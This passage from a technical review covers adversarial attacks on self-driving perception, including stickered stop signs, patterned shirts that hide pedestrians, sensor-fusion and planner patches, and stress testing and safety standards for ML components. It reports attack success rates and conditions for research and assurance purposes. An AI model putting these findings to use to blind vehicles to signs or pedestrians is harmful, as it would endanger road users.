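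Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances between the point where the detector first detects a sign and the last point at which the car can brake. They also changed the mix of sign sizes used to compute the pattern, because a sign looks small in most of the images a car records as it approaches at constant speed. Apparent size s is inversely proportional to distance, so the frequency of size s is proportional to 1/s². With both changes, the car drove past the stop line in about 70 percent of runs on average.

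Even the original attacks could succeed against a car with different settings. One of them had never worked at 35 mph, but it made the car cross the stop line in half of the runs when the researchers used Autoware's tracker settings and limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared. With a limit of 6, it failed. With the lower limit, the car has to start braking about 36 metres away, where this detector often misses an unaltered sign too. The study gives no violation rate for an unaltered sign under those settings.

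Attacks that hide pedestrians did more damage. An existing T-shirt pattern led to a collision in 47 percent of simulated runs on average, and a redesigned one in 82 percent. Speed made a large difference. With the detector YOLOv5, the existing pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph and a 60 percent collision rate at 35 mph. (The study reports no rate for an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway.)

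Distance also matters in interpreting a physical test from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). A pedestrian wore a printed A4 sheet on his chest, and a small detector missed him for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision. A car that takes two seconds to cover 4 metres is moving at about 7 km/h. A car moving at 40 km/h could not have stopped within 4 metres, so the images taken from farther away would have decided the outcome.

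The stop-sign simulation may understate the strength of attacks because it deleted detections at random, independently for each image. If each image has a 60 percent chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in 40 particular images in a row is about 1 in 750 million. Real misses tend to come in runs, so a real tracker would lose the sign more often.

### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Some of the same researchers later tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs and drove four recent car models past them. They computed the sticker patterns using public detectors because carmakers keep their networks secret. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it should have.

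Three published attacks, two surrogate networks and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests of three runs each. The attack succeeded in every run of two tests, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and failed in every run of the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for attacks transferred from one detector to another. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against one commercial car. The two findings are compatible, since an attack that works reliably on one model may never work on another.

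Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the low rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed along the whole approach, but to plant a false sign he needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds on each with independent probability f. Then

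hiding a sign succeeds with probability f^m

planting a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3 percent of the time and planting 97 percent. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks with full access to the detector, one hiding attack's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, and another's from 87.1 to 45.1 percent.

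The memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car they fooled had it. For safety, they also drove at only 5 mph, which made it harder to hide a sign from the cars with a memory. At that speed, a car that starts 50 metres away has 22 seconds to notice the sign once, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works 60 percent of the time will fail three times in a row in about 1 of 16 such tests.

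For a risk assessment, the all-or-nothing pattern is more useful than the average. The 6.67 percent is the share of combinations that were vulnerable, not the chance that a given car will fail to detect a given sign. In those conditions, the vulnerable model failed to detect the sign 100 percent of the time.

The invented car could rely less on such a memory, because pedestrians, unlike signs, move. It could treat a person as still nearby for a second or two after it stops detecting them. But it would then also keep false detections for longer, and brake more often for pictures of people on buses.

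### Attacks on several sensors

In the hypothetical car, the radar can trigger the brakes on its own. Many research systems combine camera and radar data in one network, where the second sensor may provide little backup. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They altered the front camera's images with seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion, and the radar data with wrong distances, false points or missing points.

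Strong vertical blur lowered the average precision of one detector, CRN, by 25 percent, while deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered it by only 3 percent. The blur also made the average error of one distance-estimation system five times as large. Under most of the camera attacks, detection scores stopped falling at about the same level, as one would expect if the front view was already useless and the remaining score came from the car's other cameras. The 25 percent figure may therefore understate the drop in precision directly ahead.

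Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the networks. The detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera proposes nothing, the network discards the radar points from a person in the road. An assessor who put the two sensors under an AND gate in a fault tree would assume a redundancy that this design doesn't have. The small effect of the radar attacks also doesn't prove that radar is hard to attack, because these networks use it so little.

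Zhou and colleagues altered one sensor at a time, did not tailor the changes to the networks, and ran no closed-loop tests. However, in 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues described a physical attack that hides an object from both camera and lidar at once. Wang and colleagues cite this attack as a reason not to treat cross-checking between sensors as a complete defence. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, finds that attacks on radar and lidar mostly assume inside knowledge of the target, while attacks without such knowledge are largely confined to cameras. There is therefore little evidence about how well an outsider could attack both of the invented car's sensors.

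### Driving models trained end to end

Some newer cars use a single model to turn camera images into a planned path, with no separately written tracker or braking rule to filter the model's errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against four such planners on recorded drives. Across all the drives, the share of cases in which one planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close in time to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. On one drive, a patch of random texture achieved a 100 percent "attack success rate" against another planner without changing its collision rate. Assessors should therefore ask for collision rates even for these models.

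Tests on recorded drives are not closed-loop, because the planner's decisions don't change the images it receives next. *Beyond Crash* (2026) includes a closed-loop test on a physical vehicle that should have driven straight ahead. The researchers displayed patterns for left, straight and right on a phone screen, and the steering changed to match each one. An attacker who can do this can choose where the car goes, which is worse than causing a missed detection.

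An attacker may not need to alter any image. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) surrounded two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, with simulated vehicles whose driving was meant to cause trouble. Both models' driving scores fell, and both collided with other vehicles.

### The most likely way to fail

A tester with full control of a simulator can always produce a crash, for instance by making a pedestrian leap out one metre in front of the car. Such a crash reveals little about the car's safety. Adaptive stress testing searches instead for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. With x₁ to x_T as the disturbances at each time step, such as sensor noise or a change in the pedestrian's pace, the objective is

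maximise p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T), provided that the last state is in E

Here p is the probability of each disturbance given the situation at that moment, and E is the set of failures. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), E may include near misses as well as collisions.

An algorithm learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm can treat the simulator as a black box because it needs only the likelihood of each disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. It receives a larger reward for likelier disturbances. In the standard version, as described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), it receives a penalty if a run ends without a failure. The penalty equals the miss distance, such as the gap between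 the stopped car and the pedestrian.

Suppose the invented car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. She may sprint out from behind a van, which happens in 1 of 10 million encounters, or walk at a normal pace while heavy spray hides her from both sensors, which happens in 1 of 100,000. A search for any failure may stop once it finds the sprinting case. Adaptive stress testing would rank the spray case higher because it is 100 times as likely, and so more urgent to fix.

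Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that an algorithm rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only ordinary events and never find a failure. They tested a different search algorithm on a simulated pedestrian crossing. Even without the miss distance as a guide, it found failures in scenarios that other learning methods could not solve.

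*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the existing system, and their results became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

### From a search to a probability

The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If one failure sequence has a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 others each have a probability of 1 in 10 million, the others together are 1,000 times as likely as the first.

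Importance sampling can estimate the total. The tester draws disturbances from an artificial distribution q, under which failures are common, and weights each failure by how much rarer it is under the real distribution p:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester sets the simulator so that the invented car's camera and radar each miss independently half the time, instead of 1 time in 100. Both then miss in about 250 of 1,000 runs, and each of those failures has a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004. The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 5 percent of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need about 3.3 million runs to match that.

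Adaptive stress testing helps the tester choose q by showing which disturbances to make more common. But if q concentrates on one kind of failure, the simulation will rarely produce the others, and the estimate can be far too low without any warning. Drawing half of the runs from p keeps every weight at 2 or below, so no single run can distort the estimate. The estimate will still omit any failure that neither half produces.

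These figures all describe the simulated car, and the example treats its two sensors as independent. If 5 percent of camera misses share a cause with a radar miss, the true rate is about six times the estimate, and further runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which brought the method from aircraft to cars, calls for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians. In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues used detection rates from filmed signs to avoid relying on simulated images, but they still describe the effect on real cars as unclear. A manufacturer can check its simulator by recreating its track tests in it and comparing when each sensor first reports the dummy and where the car stops.

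Nobody knows how likely a pedestrian is to wear the adversarial jacket, so the tester can put it on every simulated pedestrian and search only over ordinary disturbances. The result is the risk conditional on the attack.

### What accident records show

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the 2018 Tempe crash. The Uber car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never a pedestrian. (Molloy and McDermid's statement that it identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact is mistaken. At that point it had labelled her a bicycle and first recognised an emergency.)

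Several other layers failed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, the car still didn't brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency brake. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at its permitted maximum as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

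The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The wrong labels were dangerous because Uber had removed or weakened the safeguards that could have compensated for them.

The main open US case on poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it covers nine incidents, including one that killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. The system has a runtime monitor that is supposed to alert the driver when the cameras can't see well, but under this distribution shift it did so too late or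 not at all. Tesla has since updated the monitor, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek, reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, including one about an internal document on the value of radar, with answers due by 12 August. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on the same day NHTSA closed a case about the opposite failure, unexpected braking, because the demonstrated hazard was low.

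The NTSB did not attribute the Tempe crash to an attack, and the accounts of the Tesla incidents attribute them to poor visibility. Ten crashes are too few to show that attacks are rare. If a quarter of all such crashes involved an attack, ten chosen at random would include none about 6 percent of the time. Investigators might also miss an attack, because they could not tell a patterned jacket used in one from any other jacket without running the car's own network on the recorded images. The records also have gaps. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes, as *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* also notes. Even a complete record with no attacks would cover only the past, and someone may later start selling such jackets.

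### When a test of the model is enough

A good result for the model is sometimes enough to answer the question for the system. If the camera channel reports the dummy in time to brake on every approach, whichever of the test patterns it is wearing, then those patterns can't prevent the car from braking, provided that the software acts on the report. The tests would not cover patterns that make the car brake unnecessarily.

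A bad test result for the model carries over to the whole system only if nothing after the model can correct the error, as in a car whose single network sets the steering. Otherwise the tester has to measure the error as the next part of the system receives it. In the invented car, that means running whole approaches at realistic speeds with the tracker on, and counting the misses that last past the braking point. The earlier jacket test meets this condition. The camera channel missed the dummy in 42 of 60 approaches, so the team can put 70 percent into the fault tree, which they could not do if the figure were a miss rate per image.

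Testing only the complete car can also mislead. With a radar that independently misses 1 pedestrian in 100, the jacket would cause an average of 0.42 collisions in 60 approaches, so the team would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. The team could then conclude that the jacket is harmless even though the car had lost one of its two sensors.

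## What evidence do safety standards ask for?

The manufacturer of the hypothetical car has test results, a fault tree and several hazard analyses, and someone has to decide whether they are enough to put the car on sale. Engineers usually use safety standards to decide this. Some standards limit how often hardware may fail, but none of the published ones described here sets a maximum error rate for an ML component or specifies an attack it must withstand. Most require developers to do certain analyses and tests, and to choose and justify the limits themselves.

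A document's type determines how much it can require of a developer. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, write requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An International Standard can contain both. Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications can also contain requirements, but committees publish them before reaching the broad agreement that an International Standard needs. A Technical Report only gives information, so a company can't claim to conform to it. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

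### General industry

IEC 61508 covers safety functions in all kinds of equipment, such as a light barrier that stops a press when someone reaches into it. Engineers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how much risk it must remove. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The limits differ between functions needed at most once a year and those needed more often.

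| Level | Needed at most once a year: fails less often than | Needed more often: fails less often than |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | once in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | once in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | once in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | once in 100 million hours |

The right-hand column applies to the invented car, because cars meet pedestrians more than once a year. The car may fail to brake in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, which would be SIL 4 in the middle column, but in the right-hand column the level depends on how often encounters happen. An owner who has one encounter in every 20 hours of driving would see a failure once in 2 million hours, which is SIL 2. An owner in a crowded city who has one every hour would see a failure once in 100,000 hours, which does not reach SIL 1.

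Engineers calculate these rates only for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, including all software faults, the standard lists techniques such as code review and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. Neither the calculation nor a code review would reveal that a network misses people in rain capes. The 2010 edition contains little about learned components. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. It also recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis shows that tampering is foreseeable.

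ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some forbid it. This Technical Report classifies each use of AI by technology class and usage level.

The technology class describes how far existing standards apply. In Class I, engineers can develop and check the component with those standards alone. In Class II, the standards aren't enough, but engineers can name additional methods that give the component the properties it needs. In Class III, they know of no such methods. The usage level describes the role of the AI. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, with and without automated decisions respectively, and B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use as a development tool. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and level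 D covers AI that engineers have isolated from the safety function.

The invented car's pedestrian detector is at level A1 because it can trigger the brakes by itself. The small network that adjusts the camera's exposure for the parking display would be at level C because it can darken the images that the detector receives. The detector's class is harder to assign. An assessor who believes that road tests, a radar and a runtime monitor together control the risk would choose Class II, and one who doubts this would choose Class III. The report compares the risk of each combination of class and level only qualitatively, so the assessors can't use it to settle their disagreement.

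For components outside Class I, ISO/IEC propose working through three stages: acquiring data, deriving the model from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, the developer selects the properties the system needs, then chooses methods and acceptance criteria for each property. The report discusses changes in the environment, drift and malicious inputs, but as a Technical Report it can't set a required standard for any of them. It also warns that a system which keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

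The planned successor, the TS 22440 series, would add requirements, which are in Part 1. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 gives examples, and BSI says its scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

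None of the three parts was ready for use at the latest recorded stage. Part 3 was a committee draft whose ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Parts 1 and 2 were registered as projects in May 2024, and their catalogue entries list no publication. A company can use the drafts to prepare, but to get a certificate it still has to base its argument on IEC 61508 or its industry's standard.

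### Road vehicles

Carmakers have separate standards for faults and for insufficient functions. According to *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have correctly implemented the specified function, and ISO 21448 covers whether that function is itself safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers whether an AI system's decisions deserve trust.

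Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well the people involved could still prevent harm). These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures at level D, the standard gives a target of less than one in 100 million hours. For software, it requires methods such as reviews, analyses and tests that show how much of the code has run. Code coverage is weak evidence for a neural network, because processing a single image can run practically every line of its program. The 2018 edition also requires a company's safety and cybersecurity teams to exchange information, but contains no test for adversarial inputs.

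ISO 21448, published in 2022, asks developers to look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the ones they know about, and search for unknown ones, for instance in long test drives. The aim is to leave few hazardous scenarios, known or unknown. It is therefore the main standard for evidence about distribution shift, and it has an annex on machine learning. It requires a criterion for acceptable risk but lets the developer choose it. If the team for the invented car accepted one needless hard braking in 10,000 kilometres, it would need about 30,000 representative kilometres without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the car meets this criterion. The standard does not cover attacks.

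UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not normally apply to the invented car. It requires a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) and an independent assessment of that case. Its long lists of prompts remind developers of topics they might forget, including weaknesses in training data. Once the vehicles are on the road, developers must also track indicators that would show if part of the argument was wrong. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable crash rate, and it requires a security plan without specifying the methods.

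### Why the automotive AI specification sets no limit

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. It covers some systems that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It contains guidance as well as requirements, which concern what developers must do and justify. It doesn't cover the hazard analysis of the vehicle, which engineers carry out under the older standards.

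ISO explains that AI uses and their safety needs vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. The invented car illustrates the problem, because its camera's limit is about six times stricter if a few of the camera's misses share a cause with the radar's. A fixed limit in the standard would be too lax if the sensors share those failures or needlessly strict if they fail independently.

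This is a sound reason for not setting a universal error rate, but it makes the assessor's work harder. Two manufacturers can choose different limits for similar cars, and both can follow the specification and present a well-organized argument. The assessor has to check whether each limit follows from that car's hazards, and whether the tests could have shown that the component exceeds the limit.

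The specification requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, analyse and document the datasets, verify the trained component, validate the complete system, and plan for monitoring and retraining. According to Ansys, a maker of engineering software, the specification's validation methods include robustness testing, and its analysis techniques include fault trees, FMEA, STPA and HAZOP. The contents include an annex with a worked STPA example but no clause or annex specifically about attacks. ISO published the specification in December 2024 and already lists it for revision.

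### A worked example: detecting stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, shows what the evidence might look like. Its example is a camera-based road sign detector in an autonomous vehicle on British roads. The example covers insufficient performance but not hardware faults, and it goes through the process once, while a real project would repeat it many times.

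The work begins with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, and convert this into a probability of missing any one sign. Then they consider the frame rate of the camera, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the distance in which the vehicle can stop. The results are three safety requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95 percent of images taken within 80 metres of one.
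- It must not falsely report a sign "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins never gives the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader can't check whether the 95 percent follows from it. The figure also doesn't specify how the misses may be distributed. A vehicle travelling 80 metres at 50 km/h takes about 173 images at 30 images a second. If the requirement applies to every approach, the detector may miss the sign in 8 of those images, and eight misses in a row would be enough for some of the trackers described earlier to lose the sign. If it applies to all images pooled together, the detector could miss one sign in 20 entirely.

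The rule on false reports is ambiguous, but it presumably requires the detector to report no sign in more than 99 percent of the images that contain none. At 30 images a second, this would still allow a false report every three or four seconds, so the software would need another filter before it braked.

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into one for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score averages precision, the share of reports that are correct, over all levels of recall, the share of signs found. Only boxes that overlap the true position well enough count as correct. A detector can reach the required score and still violate the original requirement. Suppose a detector makes no false reports but never finds 8 percent of the signs in the test images. Its average precision is 0.92, so it passes, although it misses more than the permitted 5 percent.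 Hawkins says developers have to justify the threshold against all three safety requirements. In this case they would need to test recall separately.

A further requirement is that the detector keep its score across a range of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
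| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may not occur in practice. The data must include every combination that can occur. The images must also resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and show only signs found on British roads. Annotators must draw a box around the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden, and each sign must appear equally often.

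The example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of 30 images per combination, or fewer than one per combination and class. The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but the dataset still lacks some signs in the British regulations, including those found only in Britain. They balance the dataset by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarding surplus speed-limit images. Where there are too few images of bad weather, they add artificial fog, rain and glare.

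The developers then train many versions of a network first built for an autonomous truck, discard those that fail the performance and robustness tests, and choose the version with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. They log their decisions. People who did not develop the network prepare a separate verification dataset, which includes extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

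In the final test, software adds more and more artificial haze to the images. The chosen network scores at least 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on the tool's scale. Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver, but the example includes no measurements of drivers and no indication of whether a haze of 0.5 corresponds to low, medium or high fog. The result would become useful if engineers measured how far a camera can see at that setting and then restricted the vehicle to clearer conditions. Such a restriction, which Hawkins mentions as a possible response, would limit the operational design domain, but the test still wouldn't show how often the vehicle misses a sign inside it.

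The example includes damaged and partly hidden signs, but no attack test that searches for the damage that would fool this network. A team could meet every requirement in the example and still have a detector that fails whenever someone puts a particular sticker on a stop sign. To cover this, the team could require the detector to recognize stickered signs while the vehicle can still brake in time, and specify the sticker attacks, distances and lighting for the test.

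### Aviation

Aircraft regulators set strict numerical limits on failures. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. For conventional software, engineers follow a development process that gets more demanding as the possible consequences of an error get worse, rather than assigning the software a failure rate in that calculation. The process relies on tracing code to written requirements, so it doesn't carry over to a neural network.

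The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on a substitute called learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The objectives cover data, training, verification, safety assessment and information security, and developers of less critical applications have fewer to meet. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. It does not have the force of a regulation, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper includes partly worked examples, such as a visual landing system from Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing.

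EASA has not finished its formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had yet to publish its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

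In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft greatly widens the scope by adding systems that learn from rewards, systems that use explicit rules and knowledge, and operations in which no person may be present. However, applicants still have no final specifications for the simpler cases.

In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented a paper to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that lists the evidence it expects. Applicants should define the intended function and its limits, show that their data represent the operational domain, and test robustness and performance in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. They should also explain how they will detect data drift and cyber threats after deployment. EASA insists that AI must not lower existing safety expectations, but the paper contains no accuracy threshold or standard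 attack. The developer of a runway detector, for example, would have to derive both from the aircraft's safety assessment.

The aviation industry is writing its own process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The joint committee began work in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Worked use cases and other supporting information should follow in June 2027.

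The working group is also drafting a separate report on information security, with a target of December 2026. This division makes sense for specialists, but it creates a risk that a company will follow the development standard carefully and leave adversarial inputs to a security team that has never seen the fault tree.

### Medical devices

The FDA treats an AI-enabled device primarily as a medical device. The manufacturer must meet the legal requirements for that type of device, usually by showing that it is safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA guidance describes how to do this but does not bind the manufacturer, who can propose another way.

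The most relevant document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions, which covers the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring in use. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training data, keep test data separate from training data, and show that the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends that they report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups, such as different ages or types of scanner. Results for each group can reveal a weakness that an overall average can't show, such as software for retinal photographs that misses more diseased eyes with one make of camera.

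The FDA's draft sets no general accuracy threshold, because a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences for different devices. Its cybersecurity section lists attacks on models, including poisoned training data and inputs altered to evade detection. The FDA asks manufacturers to address such threats where they apply, but the draft does not define a standard attack or a tolerable rate of successful attacks. Applicants should check whether the FDA has issued a final version before relying on the draft's details.

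The FDA finalised separate guidance on updates in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes, the tests each one must pass and its possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a network, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new camera if sensitivity stays above a stated limit for every patient group. The manufacturer sets that limit in advance, so it cannot choose an easier one after seeing the results.

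### Evidence, numbers and attacks compared

The table gives the position in autumn 2026. "No ML limit" means that the document sets no general error rate for a learned component.

| Document and status | Evidence named | Numerical threshold | Treatment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (standard, 2010 edition) | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates, software methods | SIL limits; no ML limit | Threat analysis recommended if tampering is foreseeable |
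| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (information only, 2024) | AI class and usage level, properties and criteria for each stage | None | Discusses adversarial inputs and mitigations |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Part 1: requirements for methods and processes; parts 2 and 3: guidance and examples | None published | Part 3 covers effects of security threats on safety |
| ISO 26262 (standard, 2018 edition) | Hazard ratings, safety analyses, hardware metrics, software tests | Hardware targets; no ML limit | Safety and security teams must communicate |
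| ISO 21448 (standard, 2022) | Triggering conditions, scenario tests, road validation | Developer chooses the criterion | Outside its scope |
| UL 4600 (standard, third edition 2023) | Safety case, independent assessment, indicators in use | No fixed limit | Security plan required; methods left open |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (specification with requirements, 2024; to be revised) | AI safety requirements, dataset records, tests, safety analysis, monitoring | No ML limit; project sets its own | No clause of its own |
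| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance, 2024), and NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Learning assurance, data quality, robustness tests, monitoring | Existing aircraft limits; no ML limit in the concept paper | Concept paper has information-security objectives |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Development and assurance process for ML | None published | Separate security report, also a draft |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software (draft, January 2025) | Data description, performance by group, risk assessment, monitoring plan | No ML limit | Names poisoning and evasion; no standard test |

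## What do security standards, robustness standards and the law add?

Safety standards such as ISO 21448 leave attacks to other documents. For the invented car, the main one is ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. Other standards cover how to measure the robustness of neural networks, and the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial inputs. A manufacturer that follows all of these will attack its own camera network and document the results. It still won't know which attacks the camera has to withstand, because none of the published documents described here sets a minimum level of robustness to attack.

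### Why attack results sit in a separate file

According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), carmakers had ISO 26262 for safety but no common standard for security. ISO and SAE began writing one in 2016 and released it in August 2021. Companies also have practical reasons to keep safety and security work separate. Safety staff estimate how often something happens, while security staff estimate what a capable attacker could do. A company may also be reluctant to circulate instructions for making its cars fail to detect a pedestrian.

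The separation can hide useful results from the safety team. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, notes that adversarial examples generally come from weaknesses in the model that also matter when nobody is attacking. If the security team's searches keep producing patterns with broad vertical stripes, for example, people in ordinary striped coats may also be at risk. The safety team could check this by counting how often the model misses people in striped clothing in its road recordings, but it won't think to do so if the result stays in the security file.

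The security team also needs to hear from the safety team. Suppose the security team accepts the risk from the printed jacket because the radar still detects the wearer. The safety team then makes the radar ignore stationary objects so that the car no longer brakes for manhole covers. Now neither sensor detects someone standing still in the jacket, but the security file still lists the radar as the safeguard.

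### Threat analysis and risk assessment

The core of ISO/SAE 21434 is a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't prescribe specific methods for carrying it out. For a forged speed reading in the invented car, the steps could look like this:

1. Assets. The team lists what an attacker could interfere with and which property matters. The speed message must reach the braking software unaltered.
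2. Damage. If someone alters the message, the car calculates too short a stopping distance and hits a pedestrian. The team rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. This one is severe for safety.
3. Threats. Someone forges the speed message.
4. Attack paths. The attacker plugs a device into the diagnostic connector, works out the message format and sends false speeds.
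5. Feasibility. The team rates each path as high, medium, low or very low.
6. Risk value. It combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
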